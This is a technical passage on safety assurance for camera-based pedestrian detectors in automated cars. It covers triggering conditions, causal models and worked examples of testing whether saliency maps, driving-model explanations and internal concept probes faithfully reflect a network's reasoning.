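Each requirement needs concrete cases, and engineers can start looking for them in the operational design domain. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes how this could work for pedestrian detection. The specification could list what the system has to perceive, such as a person's pose, extent, movement and activity. It should also list conditions that may affect perception, such as light, occlusion, clothing, the number of pedestrians and the situation around them. For each scenario, engineers then specify a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing. The things to be perceived suggest features that the detector should depend on, and engineers can vary many of the conditions to see whether the output changes when it should not.

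A scenario catalogue turns such lists into situations. One example is SAFEXPLAIN's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition*, which the project partner exida Development made openly available. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) provides software for examining a car's perception and braking together in the CARLA driving simulator. One part of the software detects lanes and objects, another applies written braking rules, and a third monitors the quality of the perception.

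Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, work through a hypothetical case that shows how an entry can come about. An automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The analysis goes from the behaviour of the car to the data:

1. The hazardous behaviour is to follow the lane too fast to brake in time, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users.
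2. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do.
3. The cause lies in the specification, which does not mention hidden areas that could contain people.
4. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area.
5. The team adds hidden areas to the specification and requires training data in which people have labelled them.

Only the last step depends on machine learning. To use the entry for the reasoning requirements, the team could hide more and more of the same pedestrian's body while keeping the head visible, and check at what point the detector stops reporting a person.

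This method works for triggering conditions that somebody has thought of. Burton and McDermid point out that ISO 21448 also calls for an argument that unknown ones are sufficiently unlikely, but gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for this. Mileage statistics can support that argument, but they do not identify the missing scenarios. In *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) notes that test drives and fleet data also seldom contain the rarest conditions. Czarnecki's method, GOBI, therefore combines guidewords that prompt analysts to imagine deviations with an ontology, which is an organised description of the things on a road and how they relate. For example, an analyst who applied the guideword "other than" to "pedestrian, upright" might well think of a person lying in the road, the case that SMIRK's requirements leave out.

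Consumer tests are moving in the same direction. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, is expanding its assessments from 2026 to cover the robustness of systems such as emergency braking and to better reflect real traffic. This should make it harder for a car to earn a good rating if it brakes for a pedestrian in one set of clothes but fails to brake for one in another.

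The team also has to decide what to do with the result for each triggering condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes for detectors that use lidar, a laser sensor. The data may support the claim that the detector meets its target under the condition, support the claim that it does not, or be insufficient for either. If the detector falls short, its supplier can choose a different detection threshold for that condition, provided the car has a signal that the condition is present. The carmaker can also restrict the operational design domain or add a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle. If the data are insufficient, the team has to record more. Without this third category, a team that had filmed only five people in reflective strips could easily count the condition as passed because the detector missed none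 of them.

### Causal models of the road

A catalogue can list rain, low contrast and missed pedestrians without showing how one leads to another. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti et al., 2026) proposes models that record these connections. The models combine fixed constraints, probabilities and causal links to describe the conditions, both inside and outside a system, under which it can operate safely. People can interpret these descriptions, and a computer can check them. The models are intended to help close the semantic gap in safety requirements.

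Including causes matters because a correlation may not hold once someone changes the system. For example, Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility accompanies a higher risk of collision, but engineers often need to know how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse.

Suppose the team wants to allow the brake in rain, which SMIRK's operational design domain excludes. It draws a graph with two paths:

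- rain → low contrast in the image → missed detection
- rain → umbrella over the head and shoulders → missed detection

The team then films 2,000 pedestrians, half of them in rain, and counts the misses. These numbers are invented:

| | Good contrast | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 40 of 800 missed (5%) | 18 of 200 missed (9%) |
| Rain | 20 of 200 missed (10%) | 112 of 800 missed (14%) |
| All | 60 of 1,000 missed (6%) | 130 of 1,000 missed (13%) |

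The bottom row overstates the benefit of a camera that always produces good contrast. It gives a miss rate of 6%, within the limit of 7%, but most of the low-contrast images come from rainy days, when people also carry umbrellas, so some of the improvement is really due to there being fewer umbrellas. Because rain influences both contrast and umbrellas, the team has to compare images within the same weather. With good contrast, the detector misses 5% of people in dry weather and 10% in rain. Half of the pedestrians are in rain, so the miss rate with the new camera would be 7.5%, and the detector would still fail. Besides the camera, the team needs training images with umbrellas, or it has to exclude rain from the operational design domain.

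This calculation depends on the graph being right. If the team has forgotten that wet roads reflect headlights, the prediction may be wrong, and the table won't show the error. The team has to justify every arrow, and every missing arrow, with experiments or expert knowledge. The amount of data needed can also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no causes have 1,024 combinations, and filming 100 pedestrians for each would take more than 100,000 pedestrians. Engineers can reduce this number by assuming that some causes act independently, but they have to justify that assumption too. Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with examples of hazard analysis and safety requirements for automated driving, but they don't model a whole operational design domain or estimate what doing so would cost. Starting with a small graph for each serious hazard seems more realistic.

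### Readable models or later explanations

A causal graph describes the road and the system, but the detector may still reach its outputs in a way the graph does not describe. Engineers can try to prevent this by building a model whose reasoning people can read, or they can train an opaque model and examine it afterwards. Borg and colleagues distinguish interpretability, which is how well a model makes sense to a human observer, from explainability, which means that a model actively clarifies its internal functions. SMIRK's networks do not explain their outputs.

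In a well-known 2019 argument for readable models, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wrote that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every respect would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate, especially when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as a person's age.

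A camera provides pixels, so this last argument is weakest for the pedestrian detector. Salay and colleagues hold that more expressive models are typically less transparent, although some research tries to reduce this trade-off. The best evidence that the readable approach can succeed comes from a simpler task. Burton and Herd describe a safety argument that Burton and others published in 2021 for a simple function using generalized learning vector quantization. Such a model stores typical examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class of the closest example. Because the function and the model were simple, the engineers could establish important properties of the model and its environment with high certainty, and their argument was convincing and comprehensive. For complex functions such as camera-based obstacle detection, Burton and Herd report that there is still significant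 debate about whether a convincing argument is possible.

Examining an opaque model after training lets the team keep the most accurate detector, but the findings may not last. Salay and colleagues warn that even if engineers can identify parts of a trained network with distinct functions, these can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. They are discussing networks that control a car directly from sensor data, but add that overly complex components can have similar problems. A team that has located "head" in one version of the detector should therefore look for it again in the next.

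For a camera-based braking system, the practical choice is probably to use an opaque detector and keep the rest of the system as interpretable as possible. SMIRK and SAFEXPLAIN's demonstration both use written rules for the braking decision. The requirements on reasoning then apply mainly to the detector, where engineers have to rely on post hoc analysis and need separate evidence that the analysis reflects how the detector works.

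Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and Infineon, think this debate can draw attention away from a larger difficulty, which is that developers cannot foresee every situation on a public road, whatever technology they use. They respond to safety researcher Philip Koopman's slogan that machine learning "breaks the Vee", meaning the V-model, by arguing that this open environment is also a major cause. Their example of the hidden pedestrian supports this, since a handwritten program would have the same weakness if its specification did not mention hidden areas. They accept that opaque calculations, sensitivity to small input changes and the adequacy of datasets are problems specific to AI.

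The same distinction applies to the four requirements. Reliance on irrelevant features is a much harder problem with a neural network than with a handwritten detector, which engineers could read to see whether it used bus stops as a cue. But even with a handwritten detector, they would have to decide which features are relevant and which cases count as similar, and a readable model could implement those decisions perfectly even if they were incomplete.

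## Testing whether explanations show a model's real reasons

Attribution methods usually overlay the image with a map that highlights the parts most important to the output. Engineers can use such a map as safety evidence only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows what determined the output. If a pedestrian detector relies on a bus stop but the map highlights the person beside it, reviewers may approve a car that brakes for empty bus stops.

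### Making an attribution map

A map explains a single number, so the engineer first chooses one, such as the detector's confidence score for one box. For each pixel, a gradient method then calculates how much that score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. For an image x and a score S, this is the derivative ∂S/∂x, which has one value for every pixel. The map shows large values as bright spots.

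Plain gradients fail when the score is already close to its maximum, because small changes then make almost no difference, even in the pixels of a face. A method called integrated gradients addresses this problem, known as saturation. The engineer chooses a baseline image b in which nothing is visible, such as a black one, and the program averages the gradient over many steps from b to the real image x. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give a formula that amounts to this for pixel i:

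IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0, the black image, to 1, the real one.

Occlusion needs no access to the model's weights. The engineer covers a small square of the image with grey, runs the detector again, records how far the score falls, and repeats this for each square. With squares of 32 by 32 pixels, an image of 640 by 640 pixels takes 400 runs. The engineer then plots the falls as a map, where the squares with the largest falls are the most important.

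These methods can disagree about the same model. For example, suppose a toy detector has three inputs, each 1 if the object is visible and 0 if not. Its score is 0.6 × head + 0.4 × legs + 0.3 × bus stop, capped at 1. When all three are visible, the sum is 1.3, so the score is 1.

| Method | Head | Legs | Bus stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

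The gradient is zero everywhere in the image because the score is capped at 1 and a small change leaves the sum above that cap. Hiding the head lowers the score to 0.7, and hiding the bus stop leaves it at 1. With integrated gradients, the score rises only until α reaches 1/1.3, or 0.77, so the head's attribution is 0.6 × 0.77 = 0.46. All three calculations are correct, but only integrated gradients shows that this detector uses the bus stop.

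### The Clever Hans finding

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a horse named Hans that had learned to react to subtle facial expressions, which made him appear to understand human language. He could not answer when he did not see the questioner's face. Researchers now use the name "Clever Hans" for a model that gives right answers because of spurious cues.

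*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that relied on a source tag to recognise horses in some pictures. The classifier was an older type, not a deep network, and was built for PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a model and divides its score among the pixels. For some horse pictures, the LRP map concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the source. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse".

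The classifier's test results had been excellent. Test images often contain the same spurious cues as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, 2026), so average accuracy does not show whether a model relies on them.

A deep network trained on the same pictures recognised horses by the horse and rider, but it partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that a program had added at the edges to make the pictures square. People had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this spurious cue. The researchers found it only when a program sorted the maps into groups with similar patterns.

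In both cases, the maps raised a suspicion, and changing the images confirmed it. Later experiments cast doubt on whether maps highlight such a tag because the model relies on it.

### Randomising the weights and labels

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and comparing each new map with the original. They used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and smaller networks for pictures of digits and clothing.

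Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, although these networks' accuracy on new images was no better than chance. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

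The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, partly because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself. But the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Someone who looked only at the map's brightness could have mistaken it for a genuine explanation.

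*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to object detectors, the type of network in the pedestrian brake. However, there is some dispute about how to interpret a failure. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the weight-randomisation test depends on the task. An image with one object on an empty background gives any method little to highlight except the object. When each image contained two objects and the label depended on only one, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

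The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a medical imaging study, one type of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 (1 means identical in pattern) with the original after full randomisation. Yet the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what would be expected by chance. A team that reported only the cosine similarity would conclude that the map had barely changed. Passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task.

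### Searching for an unknown cue

An engineer who receives a trained model usually doesn't know which spurious cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reproduced this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They tied one class in the training data to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images made the model predict that class more than 85% of the time. A normal model had to stay below 10% for every cue.

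The researchers then compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue. They used a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for integrated gradients and the hospital tag:

| Images | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knees | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dogs, the map resembled the ideal almost as closely when the model ignored the tag as when it relied on it. Plain gradients scored higher for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). On images without the tag, the maps did not clearly show that a model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

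Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, also rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Those who saw maps gave the defective model a median of 3, whether or not they knew about the cue. The only group that rejected the model, with a median of 2, knew about the cue and saw the results of a concept method, which measures how much a human concept affects the output.

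*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some kinds of explanation may be effective. It compares different kinds on a common scale, including for users who don't know the cue.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) recreated the Clever Hans situation under controlled conditions. They made three versions of a set of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermark. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their score for separating cats from dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when they were tested on pictures where the watermark was no longer informative.

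The maps hardly reflected this difference. For all five methods, including the version of LRP used in 2019, pixels under the watermark received roughly twice the average importance, whatever the network had learned. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether it had been a useful cue in training explained only 2% to 3%. With some methods, storing bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones reversed the effect, although the pictures looked the same.

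This suggests that a map could highlight a road worker's reflective strips simply because they are bright. It also weakens the map's evidence for the Clever Hans finding, but not the evidence from removing and pasting the tag. However, Clark and colleagues ignored whether importance was positive or negative, which was the most sensitive part of integrated gradients in 2018. The small difference they found was also consistent, so comparing thousands of pictures might detect reliance too subtle to see in a single map.

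### Deletion, insertion and planted cues

Researchers often summarise a map's faithfulness as a number, using deletion and insertion tests. In the deletion test, a program removes parts of the image one after another, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and records the model's score each time. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. In the insertion test, the program starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the most important parts first, so the score should rise quickly. The result of each test is the area under its score curve.

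In the toy detector, removing the head, then the legs, then the bus stop lowers the score from 1 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0, for an average area of 0.5. In the opposite order, the score stays at 1, then falls to 0.6 and 0, for an area of 0.7. Lower is better in this test, so the map that ranks the head first correctly gets the better result. Insertion, where higher is better, gives 0.7 for the good order and 0.5 for the bad one.

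A deletion test on real images has to replace the deleted pixels with something. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that their ranking by deletion depended heavily on the replacement, such as black, the average colour or noise. The paper proved that this happens even for a linear model. For example, if the score is 2a + c, with a = 1 and c = 3, setting c to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting a to zero lowers it by 2, so c seems more important. But adding noise to a changes the score twice as much as adding the same amount to c, so a now seems more important. A team could therefore choose the replacement that favours its preferred method.

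Insertion gave more stable rankings because about 80% of its score came from images that were still very unlike natural ones. The score therefore mostly measures how the network reacts to pictures it would never receive on the road. With most of the replacements, the network assigned an object label with high confidence when nothing of the original picture remained. A detector might similarly react to the outline of a grey square.

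Optimising for the measure is also a risk. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) creates maps by directly optimising the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. This may rank features better, but a good score on those curves is then no longer independent evidence that the map is faithful.

Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer by planting a cue for the model to rely on. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) built 130 recognition models with 18 kinds of deliberate reliance, such as reliance on colour or background, and made the strength of the reliance adjustable. *Hide and Seek* (2026) gradually increased how often a shortcut was available from 0% to 100% and examined whether the importance of real concepts fell as the model came to rely on the shortcut.

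But planted cues are often conspicuous, and the watermark experiment shows that a map can highlight an object because it is conspicuous rather than because the model uses it. The test therefore needs a second model that ignores the cue. A method that finds a bright tag may still miss a blurred background, and an ordinary map can't highlight something absent from the image, even if its absence affects the answer. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) instead looks for the cause in the training images by mapping their influential regions. As more of these images contained a planted patch, the maps increasingly highlighted it.

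### Explanations with a proof

*On the role of explainability and uncertainty in ensuring safety* (Falconmore, 2022) develops optimal robust explanations, which cover every change within a stated range, whereas deletion tries only a few changes to an image. Each explanation is a set of input features that is sufficient for the prediction, meaning that as long as these features keep their values, no permitted change to the others can alter the prediction. The set is optimal if no other set with this property scores lower on a chosen measure, usually the number of features.

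To find such a set, a program repeatedly runs a neural network verification tool, either Marabou or Neurify. For each proposed set of features, the tool tries to prove that the prediction cannot change or to find a counterexample. If it finds a counterexample, the program tries a different set.

Suppose the toy detector reports a pedestrian whenever its score is above 0.5. In the first image, the head is visible, which guarantees a score of at least 0.6 regardless of the legs and the bus stop, so the head alone is a sufficient explanation. The legs alone guarantee only 0.4. In a second image, a branch hides the head. The score is 0.7, and the smallest sufficient set is the legs and the bus stop. The proof that the head is sufficient in the first image is correct, but it does not show that the detector never depends on bus stops.

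Falconmore used these explanations to debug models, look for bias and repair the output of Anchors. Anchors explains a prediction with an if-then rule based on sampled variations, so the rule may have exceptions that the samples missed. A verification tool can find these exceptions.

The method is hard to apply to large inputs. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has more than 1.2 million input values, and even grouping them into 400 squares leaves more than 10¹²⁰ possible sets of squares. A clever search skips most of these sets, but each remaining one needs a proof about the whole network, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the network's size. Each proof also applies only to a given range of changes, so one that covers small changes in brightness does not cover replacing a bus stop with a hedge. The method is therefore more practical for a small network with a few meaningful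 inputs, such as speed and distance, than for a camera-based detector.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, produce a written explanation along with a planned path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) generates a "chain of causation" that links a decision to its causes. For example, the text might be that the car is slowing down because a pedestrian is stepping out between parked cars. Its developers trained the model on examples of such reasoning, then used reinforcement learning partly to make the text more consistent with the action.

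An explanation can match the car's action without having influenced it, because both may depend on the same images. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that Alpamayo's path-planning module has access to the camera images and the car's recent motion as well as the generated text. The module could therefore plan a path without using the text.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested whether explanations affect a model's planned path by inserting contradictory ones for the same scene. These explanations called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration. AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD both planned nearly the same path each time, as long as they had the images or the motion history. Removing the text also made little difference. The text had no measurable influence on AlpaMayo-1.5 in any configuration, and it influenced OpenREAD slightly, but only without the images.

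Ignoring a false sentence can be good for safety, since a false sentence should not make a car accelerate towards a visible pedestrian. But if the model ignores it, reviewers can't treat the model's own sentence as its reason for braking.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a test that is closer to ordinary driving. It removes from the image an object that the model's explanation relies on, then has the model regenerate both the explanation and the path. If a pedestrian was really the reason for slowing down, removing the pedestrian should change the path as well as the explanation.

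Developers are also trying to train models to be more faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a model for an accurate path, for the required format and for reasoning that a separate critic program rates as faithful. It trains the model on scenes from the United States and evaluates it on about 20,000 from Germany. It uses Google's Gemini to evaluate faithfulness, so that evaluation depends partly on another AI model's judgement.

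Written reasoning may not remain available for such checks. Generating long text is too slow for real-time driving, and the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) discusses models that reason in their hidden states instead. It warns that a faster model could keep the better performance but lose the faithfulness.

### Explanations as safety evidence

RISE, a Swedish research institute, developed *EXPLib* with contributions from Ikerlan and AIKO. It is the SAFEXPLAIN project's open-source library of explanation methods, and it also describes how explanations can support activities in AI-FSM, the project's safety lifecycle. This can make it easier to trace an explanation to a particular model and dataset, but a team using the library still has to test whether the chosen method is faithful for its own detector.

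SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released a companion toolkit that includes a surrogate, a simpler model based on chosen features that can serve as an alternative to a deep detector. Engineers who use the surrogate to explain the detector also need evidence that the two reach their outputs for the same reasons.

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Jia, McDermid and colleagues built a partial safety argument for a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The network scored 0.923 at separating patients who would be ready from those who would not. Logistic regression, which is easier to interpret, scored 0.827, so they chose the network and explained it afterwards.

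They used explanations for three purposes:

- To check the training data, they looked for patients whose records had most affected a wrong prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients who had later needed the breathing tube again, and the researchers excluded this group.
- To check whether the network used medically sensible factors, they averaged the importance of each input over the dataset. Sedation, oxygen supply and ventilator mode came first, which agreed with clinical evidence. Ethnicity, gender and age had little influence.
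- To check robustness, they searched for the smallest changes that would reverse a prediction. For one patient, at least five inputs had to change. The researchers acknowledge that one patient is not enough.

The argument justifies the choice of each explanation method but includes no test of whether the importance ranking was faithful to this network. Without such a test, agreement with medical knowledge is weaker evidence, because an unfaithful ranking could also look plausible. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. They also warn that highlighted regions of an image may not match concepts meaningful to people, so their ranking of named medical inputs does not transfer directly to camera images.

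*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to the existing safety documents of Britain's National Health Service at five points, from hazard identification to monitoring after release. For instance, staff could check whether the most important inputs shift over time. The proposal is conceptual, and its worked example uses a simulated warning system for sepsis.

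### Conditions for a pass or fail decision

Before it looks at any maps, the team needs a precise question that can have a clear answer, such as "Does the detector rely on bus stops?" Reviewers who ask whether the maps look sensible can nearly always find some that do. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected cue and computing maps for the output that the cue is thought to favour. The team would therefore examine maps for the "pedestrian" score in images with bus stops.

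The team also has to show that the method can distinguish networks that rely on a feature from similar networks that don't. It could train ten detectors on data in which bus stops usually accompany people and ten on data without this connection, then use altered images to confirm which detectors rely on bus stops. It might reasonably require the method to classify at least nine of the ten detectors in each group correctly. Before training the twenty detectors, the team can test the method by randomising a network's weights, which takes less computation and can rule out an unsuitable method.

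A few selected saliency maps are not enough, because individual maps may fail to reveal even a shortcut that the model uses consistently. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes this problem and summarises importance by type of object instead. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that combining maps across a dataset assumes that a cue has its effect in the same place each time. Summarising by type of object also helps with this problem, since objects such as bus stops can appear anywhere in an image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) uses statistical tests on the whole dataset, which allow a team to set a threshold in advance.

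The decision to pass or fail the detector should depend on its behaviour. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, examines cases in which a cue is present but the answer associated with it is wrong. For the detector, the equivalent cases are images of bus stops with nobody there. Suppose it reports a pedestrian in 30 of 1,000 such images, but in only 10 of 1,000 comparable images with neither a bus stop nor a person. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so the detector fails, even if every map highlights people. If the counts are 11 and 10, the team has found no evidence that the detector relies on bus stops, but it can pass the detector only if the data also rule out a difference larger than the limit it set beforehand.

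The team is therefore justified in failing a model when a map looks suspicious and a test on suitable images confirms the problem, but it cannot pass the model on untested cues because a map looks unremarkable. How much a pass on the tested cues should raise confidence depends on the rest of the safety argument. The team should also generate the explanations again whenever the model changes, as Jia and colleagues recommend. For the pedestrian brake, this includes when the model is converted to run on the car's own computer.

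## Checking the concepts inside a network against written rules

A saliency map can show which part of an image was important, but not whether the network represents a head there or just a round shape. One of the four requirements for the pedestrian detector was that its inner concepts be consistent with known relations, for example that a head belongs to a person. The detector outputs only boxes around pedestrians, so to check this requirement, engineers first need a way to detect the concept "head" in its inner layers.

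### Training a concept model

A concept model is a small classifier that engineers attach to one inner layer of a finished network to detect whether a human concept is represented there. The layer divides the image into a grid and holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each position. The concept model multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

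c = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here h is the list of activations at one position, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. In a toy layer with two activations per position, if h = (3, 1), w = (2, 1) and b = −4.8, then w · h is 7, adding b gives 2.2, and the value for "head" is 0.9.

People mark the heads in a set of images, and a training program adjusts w and b until the values match the marks, leaving the detector's own weights unchanged. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) did this for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles in two public object detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, which is roughly a third the size.

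Their concept models worked only moderately well. The researchers scored each model by dividing the area where it and the labels agreed on a body part by the area where at least one of them indicated it, so a perfect match would score 1. Eyes in Mask R-CNN scored highest, at 0.44, and ankles in EfficientDet lowest, at 0.14. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, which they derived from single points marked on each body.

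*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. It explains that a concept model's high accuracy shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A layer can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. The concept model may also have learned something that accompanies the concept, such as collars instead of heads.

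A large concept model can fit patterns that have nothing to do with the concept. Engineers can check for this with a control task, training the same kind of model on random labels. If the concept model reaches 90% accuracy for heads, that is much better evidence that the layer represents heads when the control reaches only 55% than when it reaches 85%. Barez and colleagues recommend simple concept models for this reason. They also warn against treating low accuracy as proof that a concept is absent, since a simple model may fail to read information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

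### Testing whether the network uses a concept

To find out whether the detector uses "head", engineers can change the activations and see what happens to the output. One method, amnesic probing, removes the part of the activations that the concept model reads:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

In the toy layer, h · w is 7 and w · w is 5, so the program subtracts 1.4 × (2, 1) from (3, 1) and gets (0.2, −0.4). The product of w with this new list is zero, as it is at every other position after the same edit, so the concept model gives the same low value everywhere, whether or not there is a head. The engineers then run the remaining layers on the edited activations. If the detector misses many people it used to find, it probably depended on the removed information. They should also remove a few random directions for comparison, because any damage to the activations might cause some misses.

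An unchanged result is harder to interpret. The detector may not use heads, or it may have a second representation of them that the edit did not touch. Removing a concept can also damage others that overlap with it. If removing "head" also removes "helmet", the detector might fail because it lost "helmet".

Activation patching works in the opposite direction. Engineers take the "head" part of the activations from an image with a visible head and insert it into the activations from an image where a branch hides the head. If the pedestrian score rises, the inserted information can influence the output. This shows more than a concept model alone does, but Barez and colleagues caution that the edit can work through unintended paths in the network, so it does not explain the whole mechanism.

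### From two values to an alarm

Once the concept models exist, engineers can write rules about them. Schwalbe and colleagues started from the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. They checked this rule at each pixel by comparing the network's highest-level output, "person", with the body parts found in the inner layers. Each pixel inside a predicted box got that box's confidence score as its "person" value.

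Ordinary logic would force each value to be true or false. Fuzzy logic accepts values in between and offers several formulas for "if a, then b". The Łukasiewicz version is:

truth of the rule = min(1, 1 − a + b)

If "head" is 0.9 true and "person" is 0.3 true, the rule is min(1, 1 − 0.9 + 0.3) = 0.4 true. The inconsistency is 1 minus this value, or 0.6. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the pixel raises an alarm. The same calculation for other pairs of values gives:

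| Head | Person | Truth of the rule | Inconsistency | Alarm at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The third row shows the advantage of fuzzy logic. If the program first rounded both values at 0.5, it would find a head without a person and raise an alarm over two nearly equal values. The last row shows a serious limitation. If the network represents neither a head nor a person, the rule is completely true, even if somebody is standing in the road.

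This arithmetic makes sense only if the concept model's values are calibrated. For example, about nine in ten pixels with a value of 0.9 should belong to a head. Schwalbe and colleagues improved calibration slightly but consistently with a Laplace approximation, which accounts for the many slightly different sets of weights that would fit the training images about equally well.

A single inconsistent pixel is usually noise, so the researchers also scored each image by its highest average inconsistency over any window of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a typical head in their images. One pixel with an inconsistency of 0.6 adds less than 0.001 to the average of its window. If 800 of the 1,089 pixels have this value, the average is 0.44, which is still below a threshold of 0.5 even though a head without a person fills most of the window. The best threshold in the experiments was never 0.5,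 so engineers have to set the threshold using separate labelled images.

The alarm only requires the network to represent a concept, because it compares two pieces of information inside the same network. It can reveal a missed person even if the detector never uses the information about heads. Requiring the detector to depend on relevant features is stricter, and engineers need interventions or altered images to check that.

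### How many errors the rules found

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the body-part rule on everyday photographs. They counted an image as faulty if the detector missed at least half of any 33-by-33 window belonging to people. They then measured how well the alarm separated faulty images from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was about 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN. Scores for single pixels were higher, at about 0.85 and 0.83.

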